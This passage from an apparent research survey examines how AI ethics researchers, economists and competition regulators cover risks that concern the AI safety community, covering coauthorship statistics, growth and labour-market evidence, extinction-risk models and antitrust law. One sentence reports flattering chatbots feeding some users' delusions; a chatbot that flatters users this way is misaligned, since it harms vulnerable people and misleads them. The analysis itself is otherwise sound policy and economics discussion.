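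To check whether chance could explain this, they compared the network with two null models, which are artificial versions of it with no real divide. One kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but reconnected them at random. Random mixing between groups of these sizes would put only about half the links within a group, and the observed 83.1 percent was far higher than either model would produce. This rules out the relative size of the groups, or a few very prolific authors, as the explanation.

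The finding about bridges is much weaker. With shuffled labels, the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the chains, so the same people would connect the two sides of almost any division of these researchers. Research networks generally have such hubs. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the real figure from 88.1 to 50.8 percent and the shuffled one from 86.4 to 47.5 percent. The difference between the real and shuffled figures is statistically significant but small.

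### Could the sorting create the split?

The null models can't reveal a problem with the labels. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the same papers that link them, so coauthors tend to have the same label whether or not they prefer to work with their own side. In a simple example, every author writes two papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, any two coauthors share one paper, and nobody prefers either subject. If a coin toss decides the side of authors with one paper of each kind, three-quarters of the people on a safety paper end up on the safety side, and 62.5 percent of links connect people on the same side. Shuffling the labels would give 50 percent, so the test would wrongly show a divide. Coauthors who share several papers would raise the 62.5 percent figure further.

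The definition of a pure author causes another difficulty. Someone whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written a paper with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms, because the joint paper would have to fit both descriptions. Yet about 17 percent of the links cross between the groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have put mixed authors, who are 51 percent of the network, on one side or the other. Their percentages support this. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within the group, and those two figures produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if there are only two groups. Their claim that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject is misleading, because most repeat authors have used the vocabulary of both.

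Keyword matching may also make papers look purer than they are. A paper that matches only one term is pure by definition, and a paper that draws equally on both vocabularies has a 50% chance of looking pure with two matches and a 25% chance with three. Abstracts are short, so this probably affects many papers. Some terms are sorted arbitrarily. "Explainability" counts as safety, even when the paper is about explaining a refused loan to the applicant, while "AI regulation" counts as ethics. Errors like these can also make a specialist look mixed, so the sorting can bias the result in either direction.

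Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The keywords caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but they also wrongly accepted 41 and 56 percent of the others. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and two people who reviewed 120 of its decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them. But these checks show only that the papers belong in the collection. The field labels still come from counting terms, although the language model had also sorted each paper by field. Using the model's categories instead would have been a useful test.

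A different measure suggests a modest gap. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent are connected within five coauthorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are a little closer to safety researchers than to one another. The divide is probably real but smaller than 83 percent suggests, and it may be partly due to ethics research being spread across many small teams.

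### Distraction and implementation

AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers have a standing complaint about each other. Roytburg and Miller call the ethics side's complaint the distraction argument. Its supporters, including Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, say that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. They argue that these people, many of whom belong to groups that already face discrimination, would have to wait for justice until researchers had dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

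Whether concern about extinction takes resources from work on bias depends on where those resources would otherwise have gone. Regulators have limited time and newspapers give AI limited space, so extinction probably does crowd out bias in both places. The effect on funding is less clear. Much of the safety community's money comes from donors who chose the cause because of catastrophic risk and might otherwise have spent it on pandemics. Political hostility hasn't helped one side at the other's expense, since the American standards agency's instructions to scientists targeted both safety and fairness.

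The argument still matters to anyone who gives money where they expect it to make the most difference. A safety funder might skip scenarios with slow AI progress because ethics researchers are working on them. If the funder's own campaigns draw attention or students away from ethics research, those scenarios will get less coverage. The effect could be small, but the funder would be wrong to treat the size of the ethics field as fixed.

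The complaint in the other direction is that ethics researchers make recommendations engineers can't carry out. An engineer told to "make the system just" doesn't know which code to change, and more exact instructions can conflict. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. An employer who accepts exactly the qualified applicants treats every qualified person alike but accepts 50 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. To accept both groups at the same rate, the employer must turn away qualified men or accept unqualified women. Both rules are common definitions of fairness, and engineers can't satisfy both in this case.

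An ethics researcher could reply that this is why engineers shouldn't make the decision. Society has to choose which kind of fairness it wants, and perhaps ask why fewer women were qualified. That is a good reply, but it means the field relies more on legislators and courts than a technical field does.

### Attempts to join the two

If small harms can add up to a catastrophe, ethics research is also research on existential risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writing on existential risk from AI is about what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. She quotes Toby Ord, who thinks an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh describes a second path, accumulative risk, in which ethical and social harms that aren't existential on their own build up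 until they pass a critical threshold.

A simple model shows why speed matters on this path. Suppose a society's institutions stop working after 10 units of damage. AI does 0.5 units of damage a year, through surveillance and misinformation for example, and courts, journalists and regulators repair 0.3. The institutions fail after 50 years. If repair rises to 0.4 units a year, they last 100 years, and at 0.5 they never fail. A small, steady improvement in repair therefore makes a large difference if AI progress is slow, but almost none if AI transforms society within five years.

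The idea's weak point is its threshold, because societies have recovered from severe damage before and it's hard to see how anyone could measure in advance how much damage is too much. The idea also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any system seizing it. Still, it explains why someone who cares mainly about extinction could have a reason to fund work on surveillance.

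In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar systematically reviewed research on AI safety. They asked which risks the research addresses at any stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and what remedies it proposes. They also followed citations to find newer work that the indexes had missed. They sorted papers by risk and remedy, rather than by the vocabulary of two communities as Roytburg and Miller did. Under their scheme, a method for checking a medical model belongs to the same subject whether its inventor worries about biased diagnoses or deceptive AI. Like Silva's conference count, though, the review probably misses much of the work of AI companies and nonprofits because it relies mainly on peer-reviewed papers.

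Roytburg and Miller also hope that safety and ethics researchers will cooperate in practical ways. They suggest that one benchmark could test whether a model resists jailbreaks while treating groups fairly, and that conferences could hold joint sessions requiring technical and social scientists to write together. Tools that safety researchers developed to look inside models could help ethics researchers audit them. Ethics researchers' experience with participatory design, in which the people a system affects help decide what it should do, could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow.

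They complain that international reports repeat the divide, and that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) largely neglected bias and fairness. But the report involved a more mixed group of people than this suggests. Its civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which both work on the social effects of technology. Its contributors included Kapoor, Narayanan and Deborah Raji, who is known for her audits of commercial AI. Some cooperation therefore happens in committees, and a count of coauthors would miss it.

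### Looking ahead or keeping records?

The field mostly documents harm that has already happened, and some of its members defend this on principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that nobody can predict what AI will do to society, but researchers can map and study the consequences as they occur. The record of forecasting supports this view. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster in the safety community, predicted what AI would be like by 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. When they wrote their guide in 2025, widely predicted election manipulation hadn't materialized, and hardly anyone had foreseen that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

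Waiting is a problem because institutions are slow too. If a harm takes five years to spread and a law takes eight, researchers who start when the harm appears will be three years late. A good archive of past harms helps with a new harm only if it resembles the old ones. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act early in ways that don't depend on any one forecast, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report failures.

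Even the record of present AI harms is incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan say there is a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it misses harms that journalists find uninteresting. A company may also be the only one that knows about a failure, and it has little reason to publicize it.

### What the field can change

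*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is a clear case of ethics research changing a product. In 2018 they tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of all three products the following year, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon's software, which the first audit hadn't covered, and it misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women.

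The audit worked because anyone could send photographs to the software and count the mistakes. It also produced a number that embarrassed the companies and gave engineers something to reduce, so the complaint about vague recommendations didn't apply. But Amazon's result suggests that companies fix a problem when researchers find it in their own products, not when researchers find it in a rival's. Generative AI is harder to audit this way because the harm often happens in private conversations, and Strauss and colleagues found that companies keep the logs to themselves. Companies now publish little on bias themselves, so the public may never learn about problems that outsiders can't see.

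AI ethics research has less money than the companies it studies and depends heavily on universities and foundations. Kapoor, for example, has fellowships from Mozilla and a Princeton center. This funding makes it easier to criticize companies but doesn't give researchers the power to demand their data. Roytburg and Miller say that safety and ethics research are funded separately, and the largest safety funder's rapid growth doesn't automatically help ethics research.

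AI ethics' political position has worsened since 2025, when British and American agencies turned away from bias and fairness. The field's concerns had got furthest into law in Europe, where the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring. In July 2026 an amendment postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The same amendment banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so European legislators will still act quickly when a harm is obvious and few people defend it.

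Believing that AI will progress slowly ought to strengthen the case for laws about harms that already exist, such as deepfakes. A legal scholar reviewing Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for Jotwell pointed out that their objections to early safety legislation don't apply to such laws. Slow progress gives institutions time to act, but Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about American politics. In May they wrote that the federal government hadn't taken concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades.

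A rough estimate can show how much ethics researchers leave for the safety community to do. Suppose the safety community has 100 people on slow-world harms, and each of the thousand or so repeat authors whose papers used only ethics terms counts as half a safety researcher on the everyday harms of AI in use. Those authors then count as 500 safety researchers, and extra safety effort on those harms is worth 83 percent less than if ethics researchers did no such work. For harms that build up over decades, a weight of 0.05 may be fairer, because records of present harm help less, and the loss is then 33 percent. If there is also an even chance that governments ignore the findings until it is too late, the average losses fall to about 42 and 17 percent. The weights are guesses, but on these numbers a safety researcher who wanted to work on slow worlds would do more good by studying how harms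 accumulate, or by getting known findings into law, than by auditing hiring tools.

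## Do economists prepare for a slow transition?

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow progress rests on economic history, such as the decades that factories took to profit from electric power. Economists can check whether AI is following the same path. Governments would also ask them how to support workers during the transition.

Much economic research on AI measures what is happening now, such as which firms use it, which tasks it speeds up and whether anyone loses a job to it. This work suits a slow transition, in which next year's economy looks much like this year's. A separate line of research models how transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most or all of the work people are now paid to do, would affect wages, taxes and growth.

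### Why Acemoglu's forecast is small

The best-known forecast of small gains from AI comes from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) treats the economy as a list of tasks and uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage cost saving multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 10 percent of the economy's costs and software makes it 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent.

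His calculation has four steps:

1. AI could help with tasks that make up about 19.9 percent of the economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI on only about 23 percent of those tasks. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. Experiments suggest that AI cuts the labor cost of such tasks by about 27 percent. Labor is a little over half of their total cost, so the tasks become about 14.4 percent cheaper.
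4. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is roughly 0.07 percent a year.

Acemoglu then lowers the total to 0.53 percent, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

Acemoglu's method multiplies its inputs together, so a critic has to say which input is wrong. If firms used AI on every task it could help with, the gain would be 2.9 percent over the decade. If AI could help with 60 percent of the economy and cut costs there by 40 percent, the gain would be 24 percent, or about 2.2 percent a year, slightly faster than American productivity grew after the Second World War. Other economists who start from similar estimates of what AI can do estimate the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure.

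Acemoglu's estimates of what AI can do and how much it saves date from around GPT-4's release in 2023, so they are probably too low for today's models. The 23 percent figure could hold up better, because it depends on what firms find worth paying for. The method also leaves out new products and faster science, and Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. His result is therefore a reasonable forecast if the transition is slow, but we can't use it to judge whether the transition is slow.

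### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also start from a list of tasks, but they rank the tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Wages rise forever if enough tasks always remain beyond machines, and eventually collapse if too few do. If there is a hardest task, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

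Automation has two effects on a worker's pay. It takes away tasks, which pushes wages down, but it also makes the economy richer, and more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. In a simple version of the model, every task gets an equal share of spending and a machine does an automatable task as well as a person does. If k is the number of machines per worker and a is the share of tasks that machines can do, the wage is

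(k × (1 − a) / a)^a.

| Machines per worker | Wage if machines can do no tasks | Half of tasks | 80% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 13.1 | 1 |

The formula covers the two middle columns. With no automation, a worker earns what one person can produce alone, and with full automation, what one machine earns.

Going from half to 80 percent automation cuts wages by a third in the economy with few machines, but raises them by almost a third in the economy with many. So the same technology can hurt workers if it arrives before the machines that would complement their labor. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation may bring workers significant gains but gives up a growing fraction of output. This economic argument for a slow transition doesn't depend on fear of AI takeover.

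In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a worker does, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. This can happen without pay cuts. If total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 3,200, labor's share falls from 60 percent to under 2 percent. Restrepo still expects people to keep some jobs, because much of what they do isn't important enough to be worth automating. He expects computing power to go to work that is essential for growth, and an April article in Fortune (2026) quotes him as including the reduction of existential risks, though this assumes the computers will do that work as intended.

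### Young workers in the payroll data

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

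They found no mass displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

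The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not from more of them leaving or losing those jobs. Base pay has hardly moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, which separate requests to do a whole task from requests for help with one. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks, but held steady or grew where people mostly use AI as a helper.

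The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is useful for tracking firms' adoption of AI, but it can't show any of this because it doesn't count workers by age and occupation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report three weaknesses in their payroll result. Exposed jobs tend to need a college degree, and controlling for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It's hard to know which figure to prefer. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect.

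Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. The boom added about 13 points, which had disappeared by late 2022, but the gap then kept growing for more than three years and is now about 17 points below its level before the pandemic. So a return to normal doesn't explain most of the decline.

The third and most serious weakness is that the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey. The survey's estimate is also consistent with no gap. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, and some young people may have found work at start-ups that it misses. The 19 percent is best read as a finding about larger, established employers.

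### Remote work as a rival explanation

Young people learn a job partly by sitting near someone who already knows it. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms hire fewer of them. The jobs that can be done from home are largely the same ones that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

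Lambert and Schindler tested whether AI or remote work explained a fall in junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Each explanation seemed to work when tested alone. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points in occupations far more exposed to AI, and by about as much in those far more exposed to remote work. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. They also found that firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that hadn't.

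The timing also supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed. It suggests that both causes matter, because remote work broke junior office jobs into separate written pieces that AI could then take over.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test on the payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted fewer junior hires. They also found that, among jobs nobody can do from home, those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, grew more slowly for young workers. Different definitions of "junior" may explain part of the conflict, since Lambert and Schindler infer who is junior from the position and the person's résumé, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

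Danish evidence supports the doubters. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Early-career jobs declined in their data, but the decline wasn't strongly related to whether the employer had adopted AI.

AI is probably a partial cause of the decline, and a more important one in 2026 than in 2023, since the payroll gap has kept growing as the tools have improved. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much of the decline AI caused. The cause matters for policy, because Lambert and Schindler think better management of remote staff could fix a decline caused by remote work, while one caused by AI would need more drastic measures. Economists still disagree about the cause after almost four years and with millions of payroll records, even though a slow transition should give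 them time to settle questions like this.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists for forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked the same questions of 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with an excellent forecasting record and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

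The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and a moderate one 47 percent. Their typical overall forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year, slightly above official projections. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050. In that scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 to 55 percent, with AI causing about half of the drop, and the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth.

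These changes are large, but very small next to those in models of transformative AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a scenario in which full automation takes five years. Productivity can then grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. The surveyed economists imagined machines that can run companies and do housework, and still forecast an economy something like that of the late 1990s. They may be right about delays, since building power plants and reorganizing firms takes years. They were also uncertain, and their ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent in the rapid scenario.

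When Karger and colleagues split the disagreement among experts in the survey into its sources, they found that most of it concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If the finding is right, better tests of AI models won't bring economists much closer together.

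Opinion in the profession may have moved since the survey closed. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records that Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, one of the statement's organizers, both supported it, although they disagree about the size of the effect. A June article in Fortune (2026) had described them as sparring in public for months because Acemoglu's models produce much lower productivity gains. Lichtenberg (2026), who covered the statement for Fortune, noted that it doesn't claim to have answers. A month before the statement, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected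 gains.

### How many economists work on transformative AI

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists nine topics for economists to study: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geopolitics and trade, information, safety risks, human well-being and the transition itself. At least three of the nine concern dangers that the safety community also studies. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's later book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies on subjects including displaced workers and the concentration of power.

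No one seems to have counted how many economists do this work regularly. Two hundred signatures are a poor estimate, since many signatories study other things and some aren't economists. One book contains sixteen studies, which suggests that a few dozen people do this work, though others publish elsewhere.

Some of them are also closely tied to the safety community and the AI companies. Cunningham, another organizer of the July statement, works at METR. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded Karger and colleagues' survey. If this field grew, the safety community would be partly responsible.

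### What the models take for granted

Models of transformative AI usually contain people, firms, machines and sometimes a government that taxes and spends. They usually leave out what keeps such an economy running and just assume that courts and police protect owners' machines, that governments can collect the taxes they announce, and that the machines do what their owners want. They also tend to assume that when most people stop earning a living, they don't overthrow the government, and the government doesn't quietly stop listening to them because it no longer needs their work.

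Tax capacity is the easiest assumption to test by dropping it. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government takes 30 percent of wages and 10 percent of capital income, which brings in 18 + 4 = 22 for public services. Then AI triples output to 300 but cuts wages to 15, so owners receive 285. The economy is three times as rich, and in most models everyone could be better off.

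The government needs 22 to keep its services and 45 to bring workers back to 60, or 67 in total. Under the old tax rates it collects only 4.5 + 28.5 = 33. If it raises the tax on capital to 30 percent, it collects 90, which is more than enough. This optimistic result depends on owners keeping their income in the country. If they can move half of it to a country that doesn't tax it, revenue falls to about 47. Then either workers are worse off than before or public services shrink, even though output has tripled.

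Economists know about this problem. Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments should preserve their ability to raise money so that they can respond to job losses on this scale, according to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. Others point out that existing tax systems favor machines over workers, because firms can deduct the cost of automation while the state taxes labor. A small change now, such as taxing both more equally, would be much easier than a large one after wages had fallen, and would also be useful if the transition is slow.

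Economists discuss tax capacity as a problem, but they rarely discuss property rights or stable government that way, and they have fewer tools for studying those two. An economic model can include a tax rate, but there is no obvious number for the chance that a legislature keeps its promises to people whose labor it no longer needs. The market power of the few companies that own the best AI models is another complication, though economists do have tools for studying it.

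### Extinction in a growth model

Stanford economist Charles Jones dropped the assumption that people stay in control. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual chance of human extinction. Society can stop using the AI at any point, keep its gains and face no further risk.

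Another year of AI makes every future year better by 10 percent of a year's consumption, but it also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all of those years. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, society should stop once v reaches 10, when the expected loss (1 percent of v) equals the 10 percent gain. Jones starts from v = 6, in line with how much people pay to avoid small risks of death.

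The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If they value each percentage increase in consumption equally (economists call this log utility), v rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much, and the chance that everyone has died is about a third. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. This dispute about AI therefore depends heavily on a human preference that economists have never measured at such high incomes.

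The formula also implies that safety research can make extinction more likely. Suppose researchers halve the annual risk to 0.5 percent. Society should then stop at v = 20, which takes 140 years in the first case, and the total chance of extinction rises from a third to about half. People are better off by their own standards, because they chose to use the extra safety for more growth. But a funder who paid for the research only to prevent extinction would have worked against that goal. The model doesn't allow for a society that stops earlier or makes AI safe enough to remove the annual risk altogether, though either could happen in practice.

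*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year can be justified, even if one gives no weight to future generations. Actual spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of that. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones reaches this conclusion even though the right amount also depends on whether the spending works, which nobody knows.

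Jones's models are the clearest case of economists studying the safety community's main concern. They help determine how much to spend, but they take the probability of disaster as an input and don't show how to lower it.

Economists are also well placed to study whether AI research will speed itself up. They have long known that ideas get harder to find, so research needs more and more effort to keep growth steady. If AI systems do the research, better systems supply that extra effort. Suppose each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of AI's efficiency, and the number of chips stays fixed. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, and progress explodes. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

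One case leads to a fast world and the other to a slow one, so r is one of the most useful numbers an economist could estimate. It is hard to measure because companies keep most of their research private and their staff, chips and methods all grow at once. The supply of chips may also limit growth. In Restrepo's model, growth follows the supply of computing power, so it doesn't explode even when machines do all of the science. Other economists take explosive growth seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, gave it about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

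### Policies with evidence behind them

Wage insurance, one policy for a slow transition, has done well in a good test. The American program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered it to workers aged 50 and over. If their new job paid less than the old one, the government covered half of the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A worker who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above the age cutoff with otherwise similar workers just below it. Karger and colleagues report that the insurance shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself.

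But Congress let the program's authority lapse, and the program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, even though it worked and cost nothing.

It also insures people against a different problem from the one in the payroll data. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits help people who have lost a job. If AI affects employment mainly by reducing hiring, it harms people like a 23-year-old who never got a job and has no previous wage to insure. A subsidy for firms that train beginners would fit this problem better, and so would closer supervision of remote staff if Lambert and Schindler are right.

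The economists in the survey most favored retraining people whose jobs AI threatens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that 71.8 percent of them supported it. They expected retraining to keep an extra 1 percent of adults in the labor force by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall by 3.5 points in that scenario, so retraining would offset less than a third of the decline. They gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

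| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists dislike the broad policies partly because of their drawbacks in an ordinary economy. For example, they expected a basic income to reduce the labor force by 2 percent of adults. That is a drawback if employers need those people, but not if machines have taken their jobs. Economists who think a fast transition is unlikely are therefore also reluctant to prepare the policies it would need, and the public is more willing to do so.

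Economists have at least one tested tool for a slow transition and good methods for testing others, but for a fast one they have only diagnoses and proposals, since nobody can run a trial of an economy without wages. Korinek advises making policy adaptive, so that it changes as events show which scenario has arrived. American unemployment insurance already does this on a small scale, because benefits can last longer in states where unemployment is high. A government could pass a similar rule for AI years in advance, under which payments to households rise automatically whenever wages fall below a set share of national income. The rule would cost nothing in a slow transition, and in a fast one payments would rise without waiting for a legislature to agree on what was happening.

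## Do competition regulators cover concentrated control of AI?

Economists' models of transformative AI mostly leave out the market power of the few companies that own the best AI systems. The job of competition regulators is to limit market power. They can block mergers, ban contracts and, in rare cases, break up companies.

If alignment is easy, who directs the AI matters a great deal. Anyone who wants to do something large and harmful today needs many people to help, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Obedient AI systems would do none of those things. A chief executive with a million copies of such a system would have a workforce larger than most armies, one that would follow orders human staff would reject. Several independent companies with comparable systems would limit what any one of them could do. Competition regulators help keep companies independent, although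 they do so to protect buyers.

### What competition law covers

Competition law deals with agreements between rivals, abuse of a dominant position, and mergers. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce it.

Regulators usually begin by defining a market, a group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. They imagine that one company sells everything in the group and ask whether it would profit from raising prices by about 5 percent. Suppose the products are AI coding models, and 60 cents of every dollar of sales is profit. After the increase, each remaining customer brings in 65 cents of profit instead of 60, so the company gains if it loses fewer than 7.7 percent (5/65) of its customers. If more would leave, for example to general chatbots, the regulator has drawn the market too narrowly and has to add the chatbots.

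Regulators next measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. If five labs had 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 percent of sales, the index would be 2,450. If the two smallest merged, it would rise to 2,650. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, so they would presume this one harmful.

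A large market share is legal in itself. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. Even when a company has monopoly power, they want proof that it shut out rivals and didn't simply make a better product. An exclusive contract becomes a problem when it closes off so much of the market that other sellers can't grow. In both kinds of case, regulators look for harm to competition that reaches buyers, such as higher prices, worse products or slower innovation. A company's ability to threaten an elected government isn't one of those harms. A model that a lab builds and keeps for its own use also doesn't count toward market share, because it has no sales.

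### Partnerships and mergers so far

In 2024 the FTC began a study of the deals between large cloud companies and AI developers, namely Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received equity and rights to revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to exclude others. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology. The findings are useful for understanding who influences whom, but the FTC can't order companies to change their contracts through a study.

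Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began asking about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. In March 2025 it decided that it couldn't review the partnership as a merger. British law lets it examine deals that change how much control one company has over another, and it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not moved to a higher level of control since. The European Commission had similarly concluded in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control. Neither body ruled that the partnership was harmless. Their merger powers depend on a change of control, so an arrangement that concentrates influence gradually, or did so years ago, can fall outside them.

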